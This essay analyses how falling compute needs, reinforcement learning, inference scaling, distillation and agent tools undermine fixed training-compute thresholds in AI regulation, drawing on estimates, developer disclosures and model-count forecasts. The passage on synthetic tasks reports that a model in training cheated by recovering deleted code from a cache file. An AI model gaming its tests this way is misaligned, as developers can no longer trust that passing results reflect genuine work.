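Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that last possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed modern improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Going back to an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, increased it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

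A factor of 7.9 is nowhere near 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they account for a total saving of 3,360:

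- the move from LSTMs to early transformers: 352
- dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did, instead of favouring parameters: 3.7
- everything else they could account for: 2.6

The first two account for 88% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20-fold.

A 3,360-fold efficiency gain over 11 years is about 2.1 times a year, which means the compute needed halved about every 11 months. This is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate but inside their confidence interval. The result depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in data and everything after 2023.

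These findings partly support the case for thresholds. If new methods save a lot of compute only in large runs, a small developer can't use this year's methods to match last year's best model with very little compute. But this argument applies mostly to runs far below any legal threshold. A company that trains with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is working at a large enough scale to get nearly all the benefit of a new method while staying under 10^26.

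The study also challenges the idea of a single rate of progress. When ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers are compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, because their advantage widens with size. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant advantage of about twofold, so the growth is zero. Any claimed annual rate of efficiency improvement therefore needs a stated baseline.

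### Newer estimates

Estimates from the past year mostly agree that the compute needed for a given capability is falling fast, but they differ widely on how fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three well-known estimates with similar halving times: 8 months (Epoch AI, based on loss), 6 months (a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and 7.5 months (based on the falling prices of open models). Their agreement means less than it appears to, because the three figures were reached in such different ways.

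Other researchers measure capability instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. It reports faster gains than earlier work but describes the findings as broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data.

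The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the least compute any model had used so far to reach each level of capability and measures how quickly that minimum fell. On a weighted average, the compute needed fell 60-fold per year, halving every two months.

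One criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is that the results span a very wide range and shift with choices that shouldn't matter much. Another is that two large models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determine the result. The reply to the second criticism is that one capability level still shows an improvement of 3.5 orders of magnitude (more than 3,000-fold) a year without Grok 3. Critics would see such a large figure as support for the first criticism.

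### What a halving time does to a fixed line

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and lawmakers set their threshold at that level. If the compute needed for the ability halves every 8.4 months, it halves 36 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 4.3 times in three years, so a model with the same ability then takes 10^26 ÷ 2^4.3 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of the halving time.

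| Estimate | Halving time | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 14.3 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2.1-fold a year | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8.4 months | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess, fourfold a year | 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 4.5 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
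| Epoch AI, tenfold a year | 3.6 months | 10^23 |
| MIRI, 60-fold a year | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The rate in the last row implies that three years of progress would let a developer match a 10^26 FLOP model with less compute than GPT-2 used in 2019. A rate that high might hold for a few months or on particular benchmarks, but it can't plausibly have held for capabilities in general over three years.

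The other rows are still a serious problem for a fixed threshold. The American threshold dates from October 2023, three years ago. On the central estimate, matching the loss that a 10^26 FLOP model would have reached then now takes only half the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute required falls from the American threshold to the EU one in about 28 months. A model trained today with just under 10^26 FLOP predicts text as well as one trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the methods of 2023, but it is still exempt from the American threshold.

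These calculations measure loss, or benchmark scores in the last two rows. Nobody has measured a halving time for the ability to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Even so, a fixed number of operations clearly corresponds to greater capability each year.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The most direct evidence so far that this has happened came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need.

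IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. He says that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He wants regulators to consider capability and the pace of AI-assisted research as well, and Anthropic now favours a lower compute threshold.

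On the same day, according to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that total training compute has become a much worse guide to a model's capability than its pre-training loss. He thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any training run. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

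In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison quotes on his blog. At $2.50 to $3.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys between 1.2 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. They may well have been, since a model can use five times as much compute as this estimate and remain below 10^26 FLOP.

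The disclosure is credible, partly because it disadvantages Anthropic. McCandlish acknowledges that it gives competitors useful information, and he expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But the disclosure also makes the company look good, since he presents Anthropic as more efficient than its rivals, though he admits he can't see their figures.

McCandlish's statement leaves out most of what a regulator would need. He gave no total for any model and didn't say which models were above the threshold. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released Claude model, could be one. The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic uses three comparable or stronger models internally whose training compute is unknown.

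McCandlish also didn't explain how Anthropic counted training compute. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be below 10^26 if only pre-training counted, but above it under California's definition, which includes both. The counting method also matters for models built on a shared base. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pre-training loss, 0.250, so they may have come from a single pre-training run. If so, the compute for that run belongs in both totals. McCandlish's reference to what the threshold misses suggests that he had the legal definition in mind, but he didn't say so.

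### Ranking models within a year

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this and still argue, as Transformer's article did, that the largest runs at any one time produce the most capable models. New methods spread between companies, so whoever combines them with the most compute should build the most capable model. A regulator could then use compute to decide which of this year's models to examine first, though not to measure how capable they are.

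GPT-4 is an example of high training compute coinciding with high capability. When it came out in March 2023, it had used more training compute than any other known model, and Epoch AI finds that it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, longer than any model since.

Training compute predicted capability less well in 2025. In Epoch AI's list of records, OpenAI's o1 held first place from December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in late March 2025. Grok 3, which Epoch AI believes was the first released model above 10^26 FLOP, came out in February and didn't take the lead. OpenAI's o3 came out less than two months after the company's larger GPT-4.5 and easily beat it in Kaplan's comparison.

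Both cases involve reasoning models, which gain much of their ability after pre-training. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Before then, training compute was already growing about fivefold a year, so that growth is unlikely to explain the difference.

The most recent comparison is less certain but more striking. It uses Anthropic's version of the index:

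| Model | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 | Undisclosed; nearly 10^27 by an outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | Undisclosed; most 2026 Claude models are below 10^26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | Undisclosed; most 2026 Claude models are below 10^26 |

If either Claude model was trained with less than 10^26 floating-point operations, it matched a competing model that used about ten times as much compute. The scores are close, which suggests that training compute can't be used to rank these models by capability. The small differences don't show which model is better, because, as 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

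A tenfold difference in efficiency equals more than two years of progress if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, and a full year even if efficiency improves tenfold annually. Anthropic may be that far ahead in training methods, but the outside estimate for Astra may also be too high, or the two figures may count different things. A regulator with access to both companies' records could find out, but outsiders can't. Most attempts to test the defenders' claim with current data have the same problem.

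Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems, since its models are more likely to share methods and data. Kaplan's figures include four Claude models released between June and September 2026 and the three internal models. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower pre-training loss has the higher capability score. The exception is an internal model from August, which scored slightly below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. This is good evidence that stronger pre-training still produces stronger models. But Anthropic published no compute figures for these models, so the lower losses could have come from larger runs or from better methods.

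Very large differences in training compute probably still predict which model is more capable. Two current models that differ by a factor of 1,000 are unlikely to be equally capable, because no company's methods are plausibly good enough to make up that difference. A tenfold difference is a less reliable guide, and most of the leading developers' models now seem to be within about a factor of ten of 10^26 operations.

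## Capability gained outside the main training run

Pre-training once took nearly all of a language model's training compute, so a single number described most of what its developer had put into it. Developers now get a growing share of a model's ability outside pre-training, by training it on its own attempts at problems, letting it reason for longer, training it to copy a stronger model's answers, or connecting it to better software. Some of these methods add no operations to the official total, and the others often add far fewer than pre-training would have needed for the same improvement.

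### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model has to write its own training material. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first stage of its R1 reasoning model. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program scores them, and the software reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The 6PD formula assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate each token, which takes an extra forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. A developer that applies the formula only to pre-training tokens omits this whole stage. Adding the answers to D counts the training on them but not the compute used to generate them. When every answer to a question gets the same score, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them, but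 generating them still uses compute.

In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated R1-Zero's total from DeepSeek's papers. It assumed 1,024 questions per round and 64 answers per question, as in earlier DeepSeek work, and counted 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token:

- 8,000 rounds × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens
- (2.1 × 10^12) × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate is about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute, and it is the source of the 20% figure that Erben and colleagues cite. It is almost certainly too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a later figure from DeepSeek of 100,000 H800 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the pre-training time. To do the amount of computation Epoch AI estimated in those hours, each chip would have had to run at 87% of its peak 8-bit speed.

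Reinforcement learning runs much more slowly than that, because generating answers uses chips inefficiently. In its cost calculations, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20%, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At those rates and the 16-bit peak, 100,000 chip-hours yield 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.5% to 2% of the pre-training total. A company that says it used half its training compute for reinforcement learning may mean half the chip-hours, which could be a much smaller share of the FLOP.

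The share has grown quickly since then. Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, and that post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training.

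| Model | Post-training compared with pre-training | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most models before September 2024 | About 1% | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of chip-hours | Developer's figure |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Roughly equal | Second-hand report |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | More than 100% | Developer's statement |

The estimate in the first row comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It finds that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Had the old trend continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

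According to Epoch AI, the new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that used to need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. A reduction of this size can take a model below the American legal threshold. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold, but one that matches its performance with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning uses 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total and falls far below it, even though the law counts every operation.

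Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth then raises total training compute substantially. The outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra fit this prediction.

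Reinforcement learning also has a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a model's pass rate on a set of problems with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid the amount of compute that brings half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B = 1, the model passes 40% of the problems at C_mid, 56% at ten times that compute and 59.6% at a hundred times. Different training methods have different ceilings, so a developer whose model stops improving can look for a method with a higher one.

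Pre-training still matters because reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 answers has a 0.6% chance of containing a correct one. If it succeeds once in 20, the chance is 96%. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pre-training loss improved what Cursor's model later gained from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law for how pre-training compute changes the later learning curve. This is good evidence that a developer can't replace pre-training altogether, but it doesn't rule out needing only a tenth as much.

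### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A trained model can do better on a hard problem if it writes a longer chain of reasoning, or if it makes many attempts and the best answer is selected. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each. With the same model and training compute, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

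The extra computation is tiny compared with training. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each take about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. No current law would add it to the total. Erben and colleagues also leave it out, because they consider inference techniques mostly a matter for the companies that use a model.

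Ord argues that using more compute at inference weakens thresholds on training compute. He cites research suggesting that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27.

That example is somewhat optimistic. Four tenfold increases in inference are worth between 3^4 = 81 and 10^4 = 10,000 times more pre-training, so the model could perform like one trained with anything from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. The gains also often level off after a few orders of magnitude, although Ord notes that companies are finding ways to postpone this. The low end of the range is below the American threshold but eight times the EU threshold, even though the model's official total is a tenth of the EU threshold.

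Ord expects several other consequences for governance:

- A company whose new model needs 100 times more inference can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, so the model's first effects on the world are smaller.
- Stolen parameters are worth less to a thief who wants to run a large business, since most of the cost is in running the model. But they are worth more to someone who needs good answers to a few dangerous questions, because more models are now good enough.
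- Inference can run in many smaller data centres, so governments learn less by watching the largest ones.

The first version of Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from February 2025, warned that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October, the paper had softened this to "potentially undermine". It supports keeping thresholds because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be high-compute models. This argument supports using training compute to rank models more than it supports any fixed threshold.

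He suggests that regulators test models with large inference budgets, and notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Another option is a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. He concedes that this would make a simple rule less clear. The lower threshold would also cover most sizable new models, since nearly all of them now reason at length.

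### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, the parent model may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find good ways of reasoning, but the small model only has to imitate the results.

DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025. It took a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an R1 checkpoint. Alibaba's pre-training had used about 19 trillion tokens. With Epoch AI's estimate of 8,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data:

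- Pre-training: 6 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (19 × 10^12) ≈ 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP
- Distillation: 6 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (6.4 × 10^9) × 2 ≈ 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP

The second step adds less than 0.1% to the total and takes about 400 H100-hours, which cost $1,000 to $1,400. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model solved 55.5% of the problems on the exam OpenAI had used for o1. R1 solved 79.8%, and GPT-4o, a far larger model without this kind of training, solved 9.3%. A model trained with less than a tenth of the compute set by the EU threshold had thus acquired much of R1's skill in competition mathematics.

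The skill was narrow, however. On graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 49%, about the same as GPT-4o and well below R1's 71.5%. Erben and colleagues describe a similar case, in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school-level word problems from 45% to 68% and took about 2% more compute. They add that small models seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects.

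DeepSeek also compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47% on the mathematics exam after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1. A small developer with access to a stronger model can get better results at lower cost by distilling from it than by using reinforcement learning directly.

The EU's inclusive count barely changes this, because it exempts the parent model's training and adds only the compute used to generate private examples. For R1's 6.4 billion tokens, that is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or twice that with DeepSeek's compute-heavy attention included. Even if DeepSeek had discarded 99 examples for each one it kept, generating them all would have added at most about a tenth to the small model's total.

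Synthetic data can also consist of new problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor created 25 times more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 than for the previous version. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from working software, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the software's own tests check the result. These tasks let a developer continue reinforcement learning after a model has mastered the existing problems. They also gave the model chances to cheat, and in one case it recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file.

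A developer can also turn inference into training by repeatedly using extra inference compute to get better answers from a model, then training the model to produce those answers without the extra compute. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, through what Ord calculates were about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. The final network had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is still professional level. Ord thinks the same process might work for language models, but he had not seen a company succeed with it. If one does, the EU's count will include the compute used.

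### Tools and agent software

Agent software lets a model search files, run programs, read the results and try again. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to any count of training compute. In 2024, Princeton researchers measured the effect of one such system, SWE-agent, on a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when given only the bug report and some relevant files, and 12.5% when it used SWE-agent's tools.

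Much of that ninefold gain may come from removing an obstacle, since a human programmer who couldn't run code would also do badly. But regulators care about what people can do with a model, and a test without good tools would have missed most of this ability.

The line between model and software is also becoming less clear. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trains its models in a simulated copy of its own agent software. Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents. Such results measure the model and software together, and companies commonly report benchmark scores with each model running in its own developer's software. A regulator can't easily tell how well the model would score in other software.

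### Repeated updates to one model

Developers can keep improving a model without repeating its pre-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone.

Whether the official total includes compute from earlier updates depends on how the developer builds each version. Suppose the base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and each update takes 10^25. If the developer trains each version on top of the last, the seventh update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold. If it trains each version from the base model instead, every updated version has a total of 5 × 10^25.

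Ability can still accumulate in the second case, because each version can learn from the previous version's answers. For R1, for example, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to produce a strong reasoning checkpoint, had it write about 600,000 examples, and then went back to the original V3 base model and fine-tuned it on those examples. The checkpoint arguably became a distillation parent, in which case its reinforcement learning doesn't count towards R1's total in the EU. That reinforcement learning used little compute for R1, but for a model like Composer 1.5 the same sequence could remove more than half of the total.

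Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates make it hard to say when a modified model has become a new one. Regulators could address this by adding the compute of every earlier version whose outputs a developer used in training, but then using even a few outputs would add that version's entire training compute to the total.

### What wider counting can and can't fix

An inclusive definition works well for reinforcement learning, private synthetic data and updates that build on one another, because the developer performs these operations itself, usually on chips it owns or rents, and can record them. The EU and the American states already include reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid a threshold just by moving compute from pre-training to a later stage.

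Counting every operation doesn't help if each operation now yields more capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists QwQ-32B among the most capable models of March 2025. Alibaba made it by applying reinforcement learning to a base model with 32.5 billion parameters, trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model. Even if the reinforcement learning had doubled that figure, the model would have been below the EU threshold and far below California's.

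For such cases, Erben and colleagues fall back on the Commission's power to designate a model because of its capabilities. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the model first. The American state laws have no equivalent.

### When the parent belongs to someone else

Another reply is that distillation needs a strong parent model, which will be regulated. This is most convincing when one company makes both models. A large developer that distils its own frontier model is already required by California to publish a safety framework, and the regulator knows who it is. The developer may have no separate duties for the smaller model, but it has already examined the abilities it is passing on.

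If the parent belongs to another company and runs only on that company's servers, the owner can limit copying by blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk and by hiding the model's reasoning. Epoch AI suggests that the low cost of R1's final fine-tuning explains why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' reasoning secret. But the legal duties attached to the parent don't extend to the company doing the copying, and copying is hard to prove. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) cites media reports that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer may therefore be unable to say how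 much its model learned from a particular parent.

The owner of an open-weight model has no control over it after release. Anyone can generate unlimited examples from it or continue training it directly. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which has about 32 billion active parameters, on roughly 30 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold for advanced models.

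The EU's rules could still apply to Cursor. If it used as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used on Kimi, it would meet the one-third test for becoming the provider of a new model, and the combined total of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold for systemic risk. Cursor hasn't published how much compute it used. The model would be well below the thresholds in the American state laws.

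Regulating an open-weight model that others build on mainly delays the spread of its capabilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability in October 2026. Once such a model is public, a fixed threshold has no effect on people who improve it with a little fine-tuning or better tools. Pre-training is still valuable, though. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute, which suggests that it expects limits to what it can achieve with open weights and post-training.

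### Who can afford heavy inference

Defenders of thresholds can also argue that few organisations have the hardware for very heavy inference, which is true of large-scale use. An ordinary 1,000-token answer from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute takes 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about two H100-hours at 10% utilisation. A company giving a million such answers a day would need roughly 87,000 H100s.

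A single answer, though, costs $5 to $7. The user needs at least nine H100s to hold the model's parameters at 8 bits, but can rent them by the hour. The hardware requirement therefore hinders anyone trying to automate thousands of jobs or attack many targets at once, but barely hinders someone who wants one working exploit or one set of instructions for a weapon, which are among the harms that frontier AI laws aim to prevent.

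The obstacle also shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to another of Ord's essays, accepts that new and harder tasks require a lot of inference but argues that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. If only a large company can afford to automate a task this year, a small one may be able to afford it soon afterwards, with no increase in the model's training compute.

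## Where the threshold should sit and whether it should move

People who accept a training-compute threshold still disagree about the number. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, thinks 10^25 FLOP is far too low for an American law. Anthropic wants the rules for large developers to start there, at a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. Erben and colleagues advised the European Commission to aim to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means changing the number as the field grows. The dispute is partly about who pays for regulation, but it is also hard to settle because one trend favors raising the number and another favors lowering it.

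### Larger runs and better methods

The argument for raising a fixed threshold is that training runs keep growing, so it covers more models every year, including more that are well behind the best. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts this growth at four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. But training methods also keep improving, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

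Suppose lawmakers choose 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, when the largest known run is about 10^27, and want the number to do the same job in December 2028. If its job is to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest run, it has to rise. If its job is to cover every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today, it has to fall. With fivefold annual growth in the largest run, and the compute needed for a given performance halving every 8.4 months (the central estimate by Ho and colleagues):

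- Same distance from the largest run: 10^26 × 5^2 = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP
- Same capability: 10^26 ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

After two years, the thresholds needed for the two purposes would differ by a factor of about 180. A threshold left at 10^26 would be 25 times too low for the first purpose and seven times too high for the second.

Both rates are uncertain. By outside estimates, the largest known run grew only about threefold a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At that pace, the first answer is 9 × 10^26. If methods improve tenfold a year, the second is 10^24. The two answers conflict under any of these assumptions.

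Whether the threshold should move up or down depends on the danger it addresses. The ability to help a novice make a pathogen is about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, so a threshold aimed at it should fall as the compute needed to produce that ability falls. If the aim is to find abilities that nobody has tested before, the threshold should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. Some dangers also fade. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less harm once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws.

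Lowering the threshold works only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, it falls a thousandfold in seven years, from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP. At $2.50 to $3.50 per H100-hour, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $175,000 to $245,000, and a regulator can't watch everyone with that much money. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) pairs duties for developers with public investment in resilience, meant to make biological and cyber attacks harder "wherever the capability originates". Anthropic notes that these defences take years to build.

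### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several thresholds up to 2028, starting from Epoch AI's count of publicly available models in April 2025.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
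| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 14–16 a year | 6–35 |

The forecast starts with the total computation the world will use for AI. Training compute for the notable models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while the growth predicted in a separate analysis of chip supply and investment was 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.

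Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total and that the rest is divided as in the past, with models of a given size receiving roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth as large. The simulation fills each size band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute runs out.

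That last assumption explains why the count near the frontier stays so stable. If a band of models ten times larger gets ten times the compute, it holds about as many models as the band below it. The assumptions reduce to a rough formula:

new models above the threshold in a year ≈ ln(M ÷ T) ÷ s

M is the year's largest run, T the threshold and s the largest run's share of the training compute for that year's released models. With a share of 15% and a largest run of 10^27 FLOP:

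- Above 10^25: ln(100) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 31 new models
- Above 10^26: ln(10) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 15 new models

If the largest run grows to 5 × 10^27 the next year, the yearly counts above 10^25 and 10^26 rise to 41 and 26, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest run is still 15. The total number of models above a fixed threshold therefore grows by more each year. Under the formula, lowering a threshold tenfold adds about 15 models a year at any level, so the dispute between 10^25 and 10^26 is over about 15 models a year.

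The true number is probably higher, especially at the lower threshold. Epoch AI's database includes only models that are widely used, highly cited, expensive, record-setting or historically significant, and Kumar and Manning warn that it misses more models further from the frontier. A law may also cover more or fewer models than the count includes. The EU wouldn't regulate a model sold only in China, and may not treat an image generator as general-purpose, but it could regulate companies that modify other companies' models.

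Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Applying the formula to the time since April 2025 gives an estimate of about 80 models above 10^25 today and 25 above 10^26. The estimate of 25 looks too high after Anthropic's disclosure, and Epoch AI's 10 may be closer. Nobody outside the companies can count these models reliably while the leading developers keep their training compute secret.

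### Sacks's case against 10^25

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objected the next day, writing that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

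David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports two arguments he made. The first is that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. The second is that compliance has fixed costs, which a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a small competitor.

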